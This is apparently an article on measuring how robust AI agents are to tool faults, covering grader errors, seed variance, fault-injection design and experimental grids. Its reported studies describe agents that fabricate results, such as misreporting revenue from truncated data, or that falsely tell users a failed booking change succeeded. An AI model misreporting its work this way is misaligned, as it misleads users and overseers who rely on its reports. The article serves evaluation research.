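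The full version of the stronger prompt also tells the model to diagnose tool errors and retry with corrected calls. On BFCL, the full prompt scored only 1.5 points higher than the version with two instructions, which could be chance. An instruction to retry might matter much more in a test with injected faults. How the harness handles earlier reasoning could also matter. If an agent has worked out that a service is down and the harness deletes that reasoning before the next turn, the agent may call the service again.

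### Checks on the measuring software

The easiest check is to publish the graded fraction, the share of episodes that reached the grader, next to every score. If HAL's leaderboard had shown "30%, with 51% graded", readers would have known that the true score could lie anywhere from 30% to 79%. In a fault test, evaluators should report this fraction separately with and without faults.

Scripted agents with known outcomes can test a grader before any model runs. For TAU-bench, a script could carry out each reference solution and end with a closing message, as the Generalist does. It should score 100%, and a lower score would reveal the problem with ungraded episodes. A script that does nothing should score zero, and any task it passes is one that the rule lets an agent pass without acting. For a fault test, a third script could use a wrong value and add a stock caveat to its answer. If the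 scorer credits this script with noticing the fault, it is only detecting the caveat.

Scripts also catch errors that make good agents look bad. Before scoring a reply, an earlier version of Santillana's harness deleted the special marker that opens a tool call, so it would have counted even a perfect call as missing. A script that produced one correct call would have exposed this in seconds, though scripts catch only the errors their writers think to test for.

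Reading some episodes by hand can turn up the others. If an error affects a share *e* of episodes, a random sample of *k* contains at least one affected episode with probability

1 − (1 − e)ᵏ

A random sample of five episodes would have included at least one ungraded Generalist episode 97% of the time. If an error affects 5% of episodes, a sample needs 59 episodes to have a 95% chance of including one with the error. Whoever reads the sampled episodes has to compare each trajectory and final state with the score. The sample should include successes as well as failures from every arm, for the same reason that reruns should not depend on the result.

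Language models can help search more logs than people have time to read. Kapoor and colleagues used one to find that a third airline agent, Few-Shot, had test tasks among its worked examples. HAL removed that agent's results in December 2025.

Another check is to run the benchmark through a second, independently written harness. Inspect Evals, a collection of benchmark software from the UK government, includes its own version of τ²-bench. GPT-5 scored 93.9% on the telecoms tasks in this version and 95.8% on the official leaderboard, so an error of 59 points is unlikely to affect either result. On the airline tasks, it scored 58.0% and 62.5%, but the first figure has a standard error of 7.1 points, so this comparison could not reveal a small error. The two versions also used different message limits and numbers of attempts.

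For logs, Liu recommends labelling each action with whoever produced it and reporting the ratio of the cost of all entries to the cost without duplicates. A ratio of exactly two is a clear warning. He also recommends reporting the versions of the grader and the task data with every score, and stopping a regrade with an error if too many replayed tool calls return different results from the originals. A strict threshold will sometimes reject harmless changes in wording, but a person can review those cases.

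After every regrade or repair, developers should publish the old and new results side by side, task by task. Terminal-Bench (2026) did much of this when it repaired 28 of its 89 tasks for version 2.1. Some relied on outside software that had since changed, and one required a PostgreSQL query but had tests written for a different kind of SQL. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 scored 12.1% higher after the repairs, the largest gain among the agents compared. Without the published comparison, someone who saw an old score for one agent and a new score for another could have mistaken the effect of the repairs for progress.

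## Chance variation between runs

Suppose a team finds that an agent trained with tool faults completes 46% of its tasks under faults, while one trained without them completes 40%. Even if the machines, the harness and the grader all work correctly, both numbers would change if the team repeated the whole study, because chance affects the result in three ways.

Chance can affect a comparison between agents in three ways. The first is task sampling. If a benchmark holds 200 airline requests, a different 200 might suit one of the agents better. The second is attempt variation. A model picks its words partly at random, so it may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The third is training variation, because repeating the same training recipe with a different random seed produces a different agent.

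### Why more test episodes are not enough

Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, separated these sources in 60 training runs of small agents that search for objects in a grid world. Suppose a team trains *s* runs of one recipe and tests each on the same *n* tasks, with *k* attempts per task. The variance of the average score, which is the square of its standard error, is

σ²(training)/s + σ²(task)/n + σ²(training × task)/(s·n) + σ²(attempt)/(s·n·k)

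The mixed term in the middle accounts for runs that do unusually well or badly on particular tasks. The task term matters only for claims about new tasks, because it cancels when two agents are compared on the same tasks and the claim is only about those tasks.

Only adding training runs reduces the training term. Suppose a recipe has an average success rate of 50%, its runs differ with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the success probabilities of the tasks are spread evenly from 0 to 1. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that σ²(task) is then 1/12 and σ²(attempt) is 1/6. Leaving out the mixed term gives these results.

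| Training runs | Tasks | Attempts per task | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1 | 200 | 6.1 points |
| 1 | 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 5.5 points |
| 1 | 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 5.1 points |
| 4 | 200 | 1 | 800 | 3.5 points |

With a single training run, the standard error is at least 5 points, no matter how long the test is. Extra runs don't remove systematic effects, such as a memory limit that hurts one agent more than the other.

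### How much one agent's score varies

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) made the largest measurement of variation between attempts in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They tested three models with two harnesses at two temperature settings, running each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 trajectories. For each combination, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points.

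Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At temperature 0 a model is meant to always choose the most probable token, but its output still varies between runs because rounding in the server's arithmetic depends on details such as which requests the server processes together. At this setting the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points for three of the six agents, and the lowest was 1.0. Temperature 0 can also change what an evaluation measures. DeepSWE-preview, a coding model, solved 31.4% of the tasks at its usual temperature in one harness and 20.4% at temperature 0.

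Small differences between runs grow because everything a model has written influences what it writes next. In one task, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens. One run then searched for a piece of code in a single file, while the other searched the whole directory. The first run put its change in the wrong place and failed, and the second succeeded.

Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many runs a comparison needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the 5% significance level, the number of runs per agent is about

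2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With their median σ of 1.5 points, a two-point difference needs 9 runs per agent and a one-point difference needs 36.

These runs all used the same 500 tasks, so the spread in their scores doesn't include variation from the choice of tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, objects to error bars based only on such repeats. Nine runs can show that one agent is better on these 500 tasks, but not that it would be better on another 500.

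### When one recipe produces different agents

Training variation can be much larger. Lee, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What vs. Learning How*, trained the small model Qwen3-4B on successful episodes from a larger model and tested it on multi-turn tool-calling tasks. Four runs with the same data and settings scored 8.5%, 8.6%, 26.0% and 8.2%.

The cause was the format of the tool calls. In the training episodes, the larger model wrote its calls as JSON or Python text, but the test harness accepted only the model's native call format. In the low-scoring runs, the agent wrote a call as text in about 40% of its turns, and in 26% to 30% of attempts it never made a valid native call. In the higher-scoring runs, including one that Lee and colleagues trained for other comparisons, it wrote a call as text in about 20% of its turns, and in 6% to 12% of attempts it never made a valid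 native call. When Lee and colleagues added examples of simple instructions carried out in the native format, text calls fell to about 1% of turns and all four runs scored between 54.9% and 58.8%.

A standard error bar would not have revealed the problem. Lee and colleagues computed a 95% interval for each run by resampling the tasks. The interval was 5.7% to 11.3% for the first run and 21.1% to 30.9% for the best run, even though both used the same recipe. If only the best run had been trained with tool faults, a reader would have seen a 17.5-point gain and two intervals far apart, and might have attributed the gain to the faults.

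| Recipe | Scores of separate training runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, without native-format practice | 8.5, 8.6, 26.0, 8.2 | 8.8 points |
| Lee and colleagues, with native-format practice | 58.8, 54.9, 56.1, 57.5 | 1.7 points |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | 76.2, 68.7, 76.4 | 4.4 points |
| Yu and colleagues, reward for the outcome only | 48.0, 46.8, 48.8 | 1.0 point |
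| Yu and colleagues, extra reward for each tool call | 69.2, 68.0, 68.8 | 0.6 points |

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a language model to reason in Greek without tools. They spent weeks building five new training sets to raise its accuracy before they repeated one run with other seeds. The best and worst seeds differed by 7.7 points, more than any effect of data or recipe they had been interpreting. Here too, the lowest-scoring run had a formatting problem, leaving out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two.

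Scores varied much less between runs in *MLToolBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trained agents to improve machine learning programs and tested each agent on 25 tasks, with ten attempts per task. All the runs started from one checkpoint that had already learned to use the tools from demonstrations, and only the reinforcement learning differed between seeds. That may be why the scores are so close, and it means the spread excludes any variation from the demonstration stage. *DAGent* (2026) reports similar stability for research agents, with standard deviations below 1.6 points over three seeds.

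Three runs can also agree by chance. If scores follow a normal distribution, an observed standard deviation of 0.6 points from three runs is compatible with a true value from 0.3 to 3.8. For Kirouane and Petrocheilos's 4.4 points, the range is 2.3 to 27.7. Even a true value of 3.8 would not undermine the main result of Yu and colleagues, a 20.8-point lead for the extra reward. A greater weakness of that result is that every seed used the same 25 tasks.

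### The uncertainty of a robustness comparison

Comparing the robustness gaps of agents A and B takes four success rates:

D = (A without faults − A with faults) − (B without faults − B with faults)

The uncertainties of all four add up. With 200 independent episodes for each rate, and rates near 50%, each has a variance of 0.25/200. The standard error of D is therefore

√(4 × 0.25 / 200) = 0.071

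or about 7 points, and the 95% interval extends about 14 points on either side. If A's gap is 20 points and B's is 10, the data are still compatible with no difference. An interval of plus or minus 5 points would take more than 1,500 episodes for each rate, over 6,000 in all.

Testing both agents on the same tasks, with and without faults, narrows the interval. A hard task then lowers all four rates, so much of its effect cancels. In the best case, task difficulty cancels completely and only variation between attempts remains. The numbers below assume that task difficulty is evenly spread.

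| Design | Total episodes | Standard error of D | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 different tasks for each rate | 800 | 7.1 points | ±13.9 points |
| Same 200 tasks, one attempt each | 800 | 5.8 points | ±11.3 points |
| 800 different tasks for each rate | 3,200 | 3.5 points | ±6.9 points |
| Same 200 tasks, four attempts each | 3,200 | 2.9 points | ±5.7 points |

Real agents don't find exactly the same tasks hard, and a fault may ruin a task for one agent but barely affect the other, so it is safer to measure the benefit of using the same tasks for both than to assume it. For each task, the evaluators average the attempts in each condition and compute D for that task alone. The standard error is the standard deviation of these values divided by √*n*. Giving both agents the same fault schedule can reduce the standard error further.

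The formula needs one value per task. If evaluators treat four attempts at each of 200 tasks as 800 independent episodes, the standard error of a single success rate in this example is 1.8 points, when it should be 2.5. Miller warns against this pooling. The same problem arises when several tasks share a template or a source text. On a reading test with many questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

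### How reporting the best run creates a gain

The best score from several equally good runs overstates their true mean, as does the best score from several checkpoints. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the average excess is 0.85 standard deviations for three runs, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. In one of the combinations that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the ten runs averaged 22.3% and the best reached 25.2%. A team that compared its best run with a single baseline run could have reported a gain of about three points even if the two agents were identical.

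Keeping only the best of several runs with faults can make an agent look more robust than it is. Suppose an agent's true average success rate on a set of 200 tasks is 60% without faults and 50% with them, and chance variation between attempts gives each run's score a standard deviation of about 2.9 points. If the team runs the fault condition five times, keeps the best score and compares it with a single run without faults, the reported gap averages 6.6 points instead of 10.

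Taking the best of several attempts at each task greatly inflates the score. In its own training harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% all five times. The 52.9% figure is useful if someone can recognise and keep the successful attempt, but an airline agent that changes real bookings usually has only one try.

Comparing agents by their best scores favors the more erratic agent, even when every agent gets the same number of runs. On one task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Claude Opus model and a Qwen model both reached 0.80 in their best runs, but the Qwen model did not reach that score in its other runs. Reporting the mean and the score of every run avoids the problem.

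### An interval over tasks and training runs

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, describe a way to include both task sampling and training variation in one interval. They call it the Multi-Bootstrap. Applied to a robustness comparison, it works like this:

1. Train several runs of each arm and test all of them on the same tasks, with and without faults.
2. Draw a new set of training runs at random from the existing ones, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. If the runs come in pairs that started from the same checkpoint with the same seed, draw whole pairs. Otherwise draw separately for each arm.
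3. Draw a new set of tasks in the same way, and use it for both arms and both conditions.
4. Compute D from the redrawn runs and tasks.
5. Repeat this at least a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

Redrawing only the training seeds or only the test items, rather than both, can change the conclusion. Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT, an older language model, using 25 training seeds for each method and a test on 60 occupations. When they redrew only the seeds, the difference between the methods had a p-value of 0.005. Redrawing only the occupations gave 0.053. Redrawing both gave 0.132, so the difference was compatible with chance.

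The method works poorly with very few runs. Suppose three pairs of runs give values of D of 2, 5 and 8 points. Redrawing these numbers can never produce an average outside the range from 2 to 8, so the interval will exclude zero. A t-interval, which allows for how badly three values pin down a standard deviation, is

5 ± 4.30 × 3/√3

or −2.5 to 12.5 points. With ten pairs and the same spread, it would be 2.9 to 7.1. This interval covers training and attempt variation but treats the tasks as fixed, so a claim about new tasks needs a wider one.

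An interval calculated by resampling tasks can miss much of the variation between runs. In Lee and colleagues' four runs, the average success rate was 12.8%, and resampling tasks gave an interval of 2.9 points either side. A t-interval based on the spread of the four runs extends 14 points either side. Its lower end is below zero, which is impossible for a success rate. This is a sign that four scores this uneven are too few for any precise interval.

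The number of training runs needed depends on the measure as well as the recipe. Reveron-Fonseca found that about ten pairs of runs could detect a 10-point difference in final success. A yes-or-no measure of whether each agent had learned the task required about a hundred pairs, because 76% of the variation in that measure came from randomness in the evaluation. Labeling agents "robust" when their gap is below 5 points could waste information in the same way, since an agent near the threshold would change labels from one test to the next.

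### What a single training run can show

Many teams can afford only one training run per arm. They can still compare the two resulting agents using a confidence interval over tasks and attempts, but to attribute the difference to the training recipe, they also need some idea of how much results vary between runs of that recipe.

If the standard deviation σ between runs is known, *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech models, treats a difference between two single-run systems as larger than ordinary seed variation only when it exceeds 2.77σ (1.96 × √2 × σ). This threshold is about 12 points with the σ of 4.4 points from Kirouane and Petrocheilos, but less than 2 with the 0.6 points from *MLToolBench*. A σ borrowed from another experiment can therefore be wrong by a large factor, so a team does better to repeat at least its own baseline. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) ran two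 seeds of its control arm, added the variation between them to its intervals, and based no claim on a difference smaller than about three points.

Small gains still take many training runs to establish. *What Broke & Why* (2026) measured a standard deviation of about 5 points between its reinforcement learning runs. The formula that gave 9 test runs for a two-point difference gives 16 training runs per arm to detect a true gain of 5 points, 44 for a gain of 3 points and about 99 for a gain of 2 points. Large effects take far fewer runs to detect. In the experiment of Lee and colleagues, the worst run with native-format practice beat the best run without it by 29 points, so almost any single pair of runs would have shown which recipe was better, though not by how much.

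## What fault-injection tests measure

More episodes and training runs give a more precise estimate of an agent's success rate under faults, but what that rate means depends on which faults the evaluators chose.

### How a fault enters an episode

To inject faults, evaluators put a small program between the agent and its tools. When the airline agent calls the flight search, the program looks up the call in the fault schedule. If no fault is due, it passes the call on and returns the real reply. If a fault is due, it usually either blocks the call and returns an error message, leaving the database unchanged, or lets the call run and alters the reply, for example by replacing today's price with yesterday's. The program logs the fault, and the agent continues from the reply it received.

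In *Bench2Robust*, Chen and colleagues draw most faults at random for each call. A call has a 60% chance of running normally and a 26% chance of returning an openly reported error, such as a timeout, a rate limit or a refused login. The remaining 14% are silent faults, in which the reply looks normal but has missing fields, outdated values or numbers that are off by 10% to 25%. An episode has at most five of these random faults, and the same tool can fail at most twice in a row.

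Because of that last limit, the third attempt always goes through. An agent that repeats every failed call therefore gets past all the randomly drawn errors, including a refused login. In a real service, a refused login would usually persist until someone supplied valid credentials. An agent that sensibly stops at a refused login would fail the task in this test.

### Choices that change the result

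A fault in a particular tool affects only agents that call it. In Kraishan's experiment, agents encountered the missing tool in 71% of its trials and the renamed parameter in 74%. Kraishan excludes the other trials, so the results for these two faults describe only runs in which the agent chose the affected tool. ToolMaze, the benchmark in *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), instead attaches the fault to whichever tool the agent calls first when several can do the same job, so the agent cannot avoid the fault by happening to pick another tool.

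A fault can also reach the agent and change nothing. Kaynar and colleagues injected a fault that cuts replies short, but in 84 of the 307 runs where it fired, there was nothing to cut, for example because the reply was a single row. They kept these runs in their results, which probably makes the fault look milder than it is.

The measured benefit of a method depends on how often tools fail. Chen and colleagues compared an untrained model with a trained one that also had recovery hints in its prompt. The trained model led by 22.2 points when 60% of calls ran undisturbed and by 9.0 points when 95% did. Its lead also varied with the limits on faults. At the 60% setting, it led by 28.3 points with at most three faults per episode and none in a row on the same tool, and by 19.9 points with at most seven faults and up to three in a row.

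ToolMaze has two prompts, one of which warns the agent that tools may fail and outlines what to do. With brief, openly reported errors, the warning raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate from 49.0% to 75.5%, almost as high as its 77.0% without faults. Zhu and colleagues used the warning only in the conditions with faults, so the gap between warned runs and fault-free runs reflects the change in prompt as well as the tool failures.

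How an agent receives an error message can affect whether it recovers. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) kept the error text fixed and changed how it was delivered. When a temporary error stayed in the tool's reply, five of six open models repeated the call at most 37% of the time. Their remedy describes the failure again in a new user message and adds a sentence of advice, for instance that a retry should succeed. On ToolMaze, this raised success after reported errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. Because the added sentence names the right action, the gain mainly shows that agents follow advice and is weak evidence that they can diagnose a fault alone.

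Wording had an even larger effect in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026), which is about the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Agents recovered 6% of the time when a rate-limit message contained only an instruction to wait, and 88% of the time when it named the call to repeat.

### Why "always retry" can pass

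How long a fault lasts and whether recovery is possible determine which behaviour a test rewards. For example, each task might contain one fault, a brief error that clears after a single retry.

| Behaviour | Brief error | Outage, another tool works | Outage, no way to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the same call until the step limit | completes the task | fails | fails |
| Gives up at the first error | fails | fails | correctly reports the problem |
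| Retries once, then tries another tool, then reports the problem | completes the task | completes the task | correctly reports the problem |

On a test made only of brief errors, an agent that always retries scores 100%, the same as an agent with good judgement, but it scores zero under a lasting outage. A test made only of impossible tasks has the opposite weakness, because an agent that gives up at the first error scores 100%.

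Real agents show a milder version of this pattern. ToolMaze counts an agent as recovered if it retries a brief fault, finds another route around a lasting one, or stops when no route exists. Zhu and colleagues found that nine models that had received the warning recovered, on average, in 81.4% of cases with brief reported errors and 38.1% of cases with lasting ones. They recovered less often from silent faults, averaging about 28% for brief faults and 18% for lasting ones.

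*Bench2Robust* has a scenario for each of the table's three columns. In the first, the original tool remains usable despite random faults. In the second, the software blocks one tool for the whole episode, and the agent has to switch to an equivalent. In the third, the software blocks every route, and the right response is to stop and pass the problem to a person. Chen and colleagues tested seven models on ten sets of tasks, and success fell in 69 of the 70 combinations, by up to 46.7 points.

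The reported scores cover only the first two scenarios because the underlying graders give no credit for stopping correctly. The scores therefore don't penalize an agent that keeps trying after the task has become impossible.

A rule the evaluators set can also make a task impossible. Kaynar and colleagues made some files unreadable and normally prevented agents from changing the permissions. When they lifted that restriction, DeepSeek-V4's success on these tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 0% to 4.2%, so the restriction had hidden a large difference in ability.

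### SSCBench: did the agent see the evidence in time?

Silent faults raise a problem of interpretation. If a tool falsely reports success and the agent passes this on to the customer, it may have ignored evidence that the report was wrong, or it may never have seen any. He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, separate these cases by recording four moments in each run:

- T_F is when the false reply reaches the agent.
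- T_E is when the agent's history first contains enough valid evidence to contradict the reply. If that never happens, T_E is infinite.
- T_S is the first later message or tool call that depends on the affected fact, whether the agent has the fact right or wrong.
- T_U is the first message or call that treats the false version as true.

The evidence is timely if T_E comes before T_S. To be valid, it must come from a source at least as authoritative as the false reply, concern the same booking or order, be unaffected by the fault, and contradict the reply given only what the agent can know.

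In the airline example, a customer asks for a different flight. The agent calls the tool that changes the reservation, but the software suppresses the change and returns "success". In one run, the agent tells the customer that the flight has changed and only then looks up the reservation, which still shows the old flight. In another run, the agent looks up the reservation first, sees the old flight, and makes the same false statement. An ordinary fault test would record both runs as the same failure, even though the agent in the second run had already checked the reservation and disregarded what it found.

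He and colleagues created 120 cases from the airline and retail tasks of TAU-bench, 30 for each of four faults. They accepted a case only after finding a permitted sequence of steps that would reveal the evidence before the agent needed the fact. They tested five models, introducing faults only on tasks the model had first solved without one. This produced 1,191 runs with faults, including repeats. The main analysis uses the first run of each case. These are its results for runs in which the agent used the affected fact.

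| Fault | Runs | Evidence before first use | Evidence after first use | No evidence seen | Relied on the false version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return flight moved to an earlier date | 149 | 149 | 0 | 0 | 149 of 149 |
| Wrong type of payment | 150 | 150 | 0 | 0 | 89 of 150 |
| Wrong version of an ordered item | 91 | 40 | 49 | 2 | 47 of 58 |
| Suppressed flight change | 141 | 57 | 27 | 57 | 101 of 141 |

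(The 47 of 58 leaves out control cases and runs that the method could not classify.)

In the last row, the agent relied on the false confirmation in 101 of 141 runs, which supports the claim that such confirmations often lead these agents into false statements or wrong actions. The agent saw the contradicting reservation at some point in 44 of those 101 runs, but in 27 of those 44 it had already used the false information. Only the remaining 17 runs support the claim that an agent relied on the confirmation despite having already seen the contradicting evidence.

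The rate for that last claim should be calculated over only the 57 runs in which the agent had timely evidence, and 17 of those is 30%. In the other 84 runs, the agent had seen nothing that contradicted the tool's false confirmation, and it relied on the confirmation every time without checking. A developer could address those 84 failures by making the agent look up each reservation after changing it. The 17 failures need a different remedy, because the agent already had that information and still got it wrong.

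The contrast between 30% and 100% does not measure the effect of evidence alone, because different models dominate the two groups. GPT-5.6-luna saw the reservation in time in all 29 of its runs. DeepSeek-v4-pro never looked in its 30 runs and relied on the false confirmation every time, so its 100% rate does not show how it would handle contradicting evidence.

A small change to the interface could also change the result, because a cue in the interface led some agents to look up the reservation. When He and colleagues removed the cue in a matched set of 115 runs, the number of runs with timely evidence fell from 54 to zero, and the number that relied on the false confirmation rose from 76 to all 115. Two teams could therefore inject the same fault into the same tasks and get very different scores because their tools prompt the agent differently.

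Judging recovery by the end of an episode can be misleading. The agent no longer stood by the false confirmation at the end of 26 of the 27 runs in which the evidence came late, but it still stood by it at the end of 14 of the 17 in which the evidence came early. A grader that read only the last message would count most of the late group as recovered, although the customer had already received false information. Correcting a statement also does not undo any action the agent took because of it.

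### Finding where a failure begins

SSCBench follows one false fact through an episode. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) instead looks for the earliest stage at which a single tool call goes wrong. It disturbs the process at four points and compares the results with undisturbed calls, on which seven models averaged 97.9%.

| What the evaluators disturb | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|
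| Description of the tools | an obscure tool name | 91.8% |
| User's request | distracting or conflicting details | 77.3% |
| Running of the tool | a timeout or partial result | 68.8% |
| Content of the reply | missing or competing values | 45.5% |

The visible error in a failed task can differ from the error that caused it. If an obscure name leads the agent to the wrong tool, the agent will probably supply the wrong arguments too, and a simple grader would record an argument error. The scoring program uses fixed rules to trace such errors back to the first stage that failed. In a small check with GPT-5.4-mini, adding clear aliases next to the obscure names raised success from 21 of 30 tasks to all 30. On 30 tasks with disturbed requests, many apparent argument errors began with the wrong choice of tool, and telling the agent to reason carefully about the arguments left success at 21 of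 30.

Models may fail some tasks with disturbed replies because the information they need is missing. The hardest disturbance removes evidence from the reply, and models succeeded on only 14.2% of these tasks. A person who examined 60 of them could recover at least part of the answer in all the mild cases, 70% of the medium ones and 35% of the severe ones. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the tasks are not systematically unsolvable, but the person could recover no part of the answer in 13 of the 20 severe cases. A model that lacks the information should say so, but the benchmark scores that response as a failure.

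### Fixing the failure in advance

Another way to isolate one behaviour is to remove the earlier steps. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a user's request and a fixed record of a failed tool call, such as one where an attachment is missing, and the model writes the reply to the user. The model never chooses or retries a tool, so every model faces the same failure, and the replies differ only in how honestly and usefully they report it.

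The benchmark has 100 tasks. Six models answered each task twice under each of three sets of instructions, which produced 3,600 replies for human scoring. The first set asked only for an accurate and helpful answer. The second also prohibited unsupported claims and asked the model to disclose the problem. The third required four labelled parts: status, evidence, limitation and next action.

| Instructions | False claims of success | Invented details | Useful replies |
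|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 22.8% | 28.3% | 74.9% |
| Honesty about failures | 9.3% | 14.3% | 89.2% |
| Four required parts | 0.8% | 0.8% | 98.8% |

In most of the tasks the user applies some kind of pressure, so the 22.8% does not estimate how often agents lie about failures in ordinary use. The false claims came mainly from two kinds of pressure. With the basic instructions, the first three models tested made false claims in 85% of the tasks where the user demanded a choice between fixed answers. These tasks were a fifth of the total but contributed 17 points of those models' 28.5% average. Neutral requests produced almost no false claims.

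The design also cannot show whether the four-part format causes problems when tools work. Every task contains a failure, so a model that always reported failure would never falsely claim success. The measure of usefulness detects empty refusals, but only tasks with successful calls could show whether a model denies doing things it did.

### Faults that nobody announces

In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, the failure is visible to the agent. Agents have more trouble when nothing signals a failure. In Kraishan's trials, they treated reported faults as a problem 91.3% of the time, compared with the 58.8% given earlier for silent wrong values. The rates for the three reported faults were within half a percentage point of each other, although one fault calls for a retry, one for a different tool and one for a corrected call. Agents apparently react more to the presence of an error message than to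 what has gone wrong.

Kraishan compared reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families and found no clear difference in recovery. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often.

In tests by Kaynar and colleagues, 45.6% of final answers across 2,100 runs with faults were correct, 37.1% admitted failure or gave no result, and 17.3% were fabrications, meaning wrong or unsupported answers stated as fact. The share of fabrications ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, and it also depended strongly on the fault. Truncated data led to fabrication in 38.3% of runs, while refused file access led to fabrication in 15.3% and to an admission of failure in 78.1%. In one run, an agent received only half of the rows, added them up, and reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750.

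Some faults might occur at harder points in a task than others, so Kaynar and colleagues also held the tool, the timing and the persistence of the fault fixed and changed only the content of the reply. Misleading partial data produced fabrications in 35.2% of runs, an empty result in 19.8% and an explicit refusal in 16.0%. This is good evidence that the content causes much of the difference in fabrication rates.

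Silent faults can look almost harmless if the grader checks only the database. Chen and colleagues' untrained model completed 33.8% of tasks with wrong values but only 6.2% of those with server errors. A wrong value arrives after the call has run, so the requested change may still go through. The harm is often in what the agent tells the user, as with the revenue figure, and a database check does not cover that.

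Instructions to be careful help much less with silent faults. Kraishan's detection rate for these faults stayed at about 60% when agents were told to check every result. In tests by Kaynar and colleagues, asking agents to be honest reduced fabrication from 15% to 6% when file access was refused, but fabrication stayed at about 38% to 40% when data was truncated. An agent that hasn't noticed missing rows doesn't know there is a failure to disclose, so the 0.8% in *Failure-Transparent Agents* probably does not carry over to silent faults.

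### Realism and control

Critics can object that evaluators invent these failures. Chen and colleagues say that their fault rates do not estimate how often real services fail, and that their faults do not come from recorded incidents. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) instead uses 1,000 tasks on 36 production tool servers, where agents meet real rate limits, changed data formats and temporary errors that a simulation might leave out.

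Two agents tested on live services rarely encounter the same failures. Suppose each call has an independent 2% chance of failing and each episode makes ten calls. About 18% of episodes then contain a failure, but both agents encounter one on only 3.3% of tasks, or about 17 of 500. Even on those tasks, one agent may face a brief timeout at the first step and the other an outage at the last. Evaluators can match the conditions by controlling the faults. *AgentCheck* does this by running an agent with its real tools and then repeating the task with every tool reply held constant except one.

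The most important failures are also hard to collect from live services. *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?* (2026) reports 21 failures from ten live servers, all triggered by harmless probes such as calling a tool that does not exist. The researchers avoided using up quotas or causing outages, so the sample contains no rate limits, timeouts or half-completed changes.

These points justify controlled tests for comparing agents, but not every invented fault is a good one. Error messages are a clear weakness. In a survey of 150 widely used MCP servers, most of the advice on expired credentials was to run a terminal command, change a setting or visit a web page, which an agent limited to its tools cannot do. Agents recovered 45% of the time when the message gave a terminal command and 84% of the time when it named a login tool they could call. A test with clearer messages than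 real servers provide will make agents look more robust than they are.

Evaluators can make controlled faults more realistic without giving up the matching. Kaynar and colleagues use real files, databases and a local web server, so a refused file access is a real operating system error. Iannillo (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, bases the mix of faults on 57,240 discussions of bugs and code changes in 1,774 public projects. Under this mix, the average quality of agents' work fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The mix contains many lasting failures, perhaps partly because people rarely report a timeout that resolves itself.

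If evaluators report results for each type of fault separately, readers who know how often each fault occurs in their own system can reweight the results to match. Suppose agent A completes 90% of tasks with brief errors and 20% with outages, while agent B completes 75% and 60%. If 95% of the faults are brief, A completes 86.5% of the affected tasks and B about 74%. If half are outages, A completes 55% and B 67.5%. A completes more tasks than B only if more than about 73% of the faults are brief, and the fault test cannot measure that share.

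## Experiments that separate robustness from artefacts

A fault test can show that one agent handles a particular set of faults better than another. To find out whether training on faults is the reason, researchers also have to control for other differences between the two training runs.

### The train-and-test grid

The basic experiment trains one agent with tool faults and one without, then tests both agents with and without faults. Sakib did this with the simulated back office described earlier. In the runs with faults, each eligible tool call had a 25% chance of going wrong. The figures are averages over two training runs without faults and three with them.

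| | Tested without faults | Tested with faults | Robustness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without faults | 89.9% | 56.4% | 33.5 points |
| Trained with faults | 86.5% | 61.8% | 24.7 points |

The estimate of interest is the difference between the gaps, which is 33.5 − 24.7 = 8.8 points. The same number also follows from the columns:

(61.8 − 56.4) − (86.5 − 89.9) = 5.4 + 3.4 = 8.8

Training with faults raised success under faults by 5.4 points and lowered success without faults by 3.4 points. More than a third of the reduction in the gap between the two therefore came from worse performance without faults, so the difference between gaps should always appear next to the four success rates. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the three runs trained with faults had gaps of 23 to 26 points and the other two had gaps of 32 and 35.

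Each cell of the grid answers a question that the other three cannot.

| Missing result | What remains unknown |
|---|---|
| Trained with faults, tested with faults | whether the agent copes with faults at all |
| Trained without faults, tested with faults | whether ordinary training would have worked as well |
| Trained with faults, tested without faults | whether the agent became better or worse at its tasks in general |
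| Trained without faults, tested without faults | what fault training cost or added when tools work |

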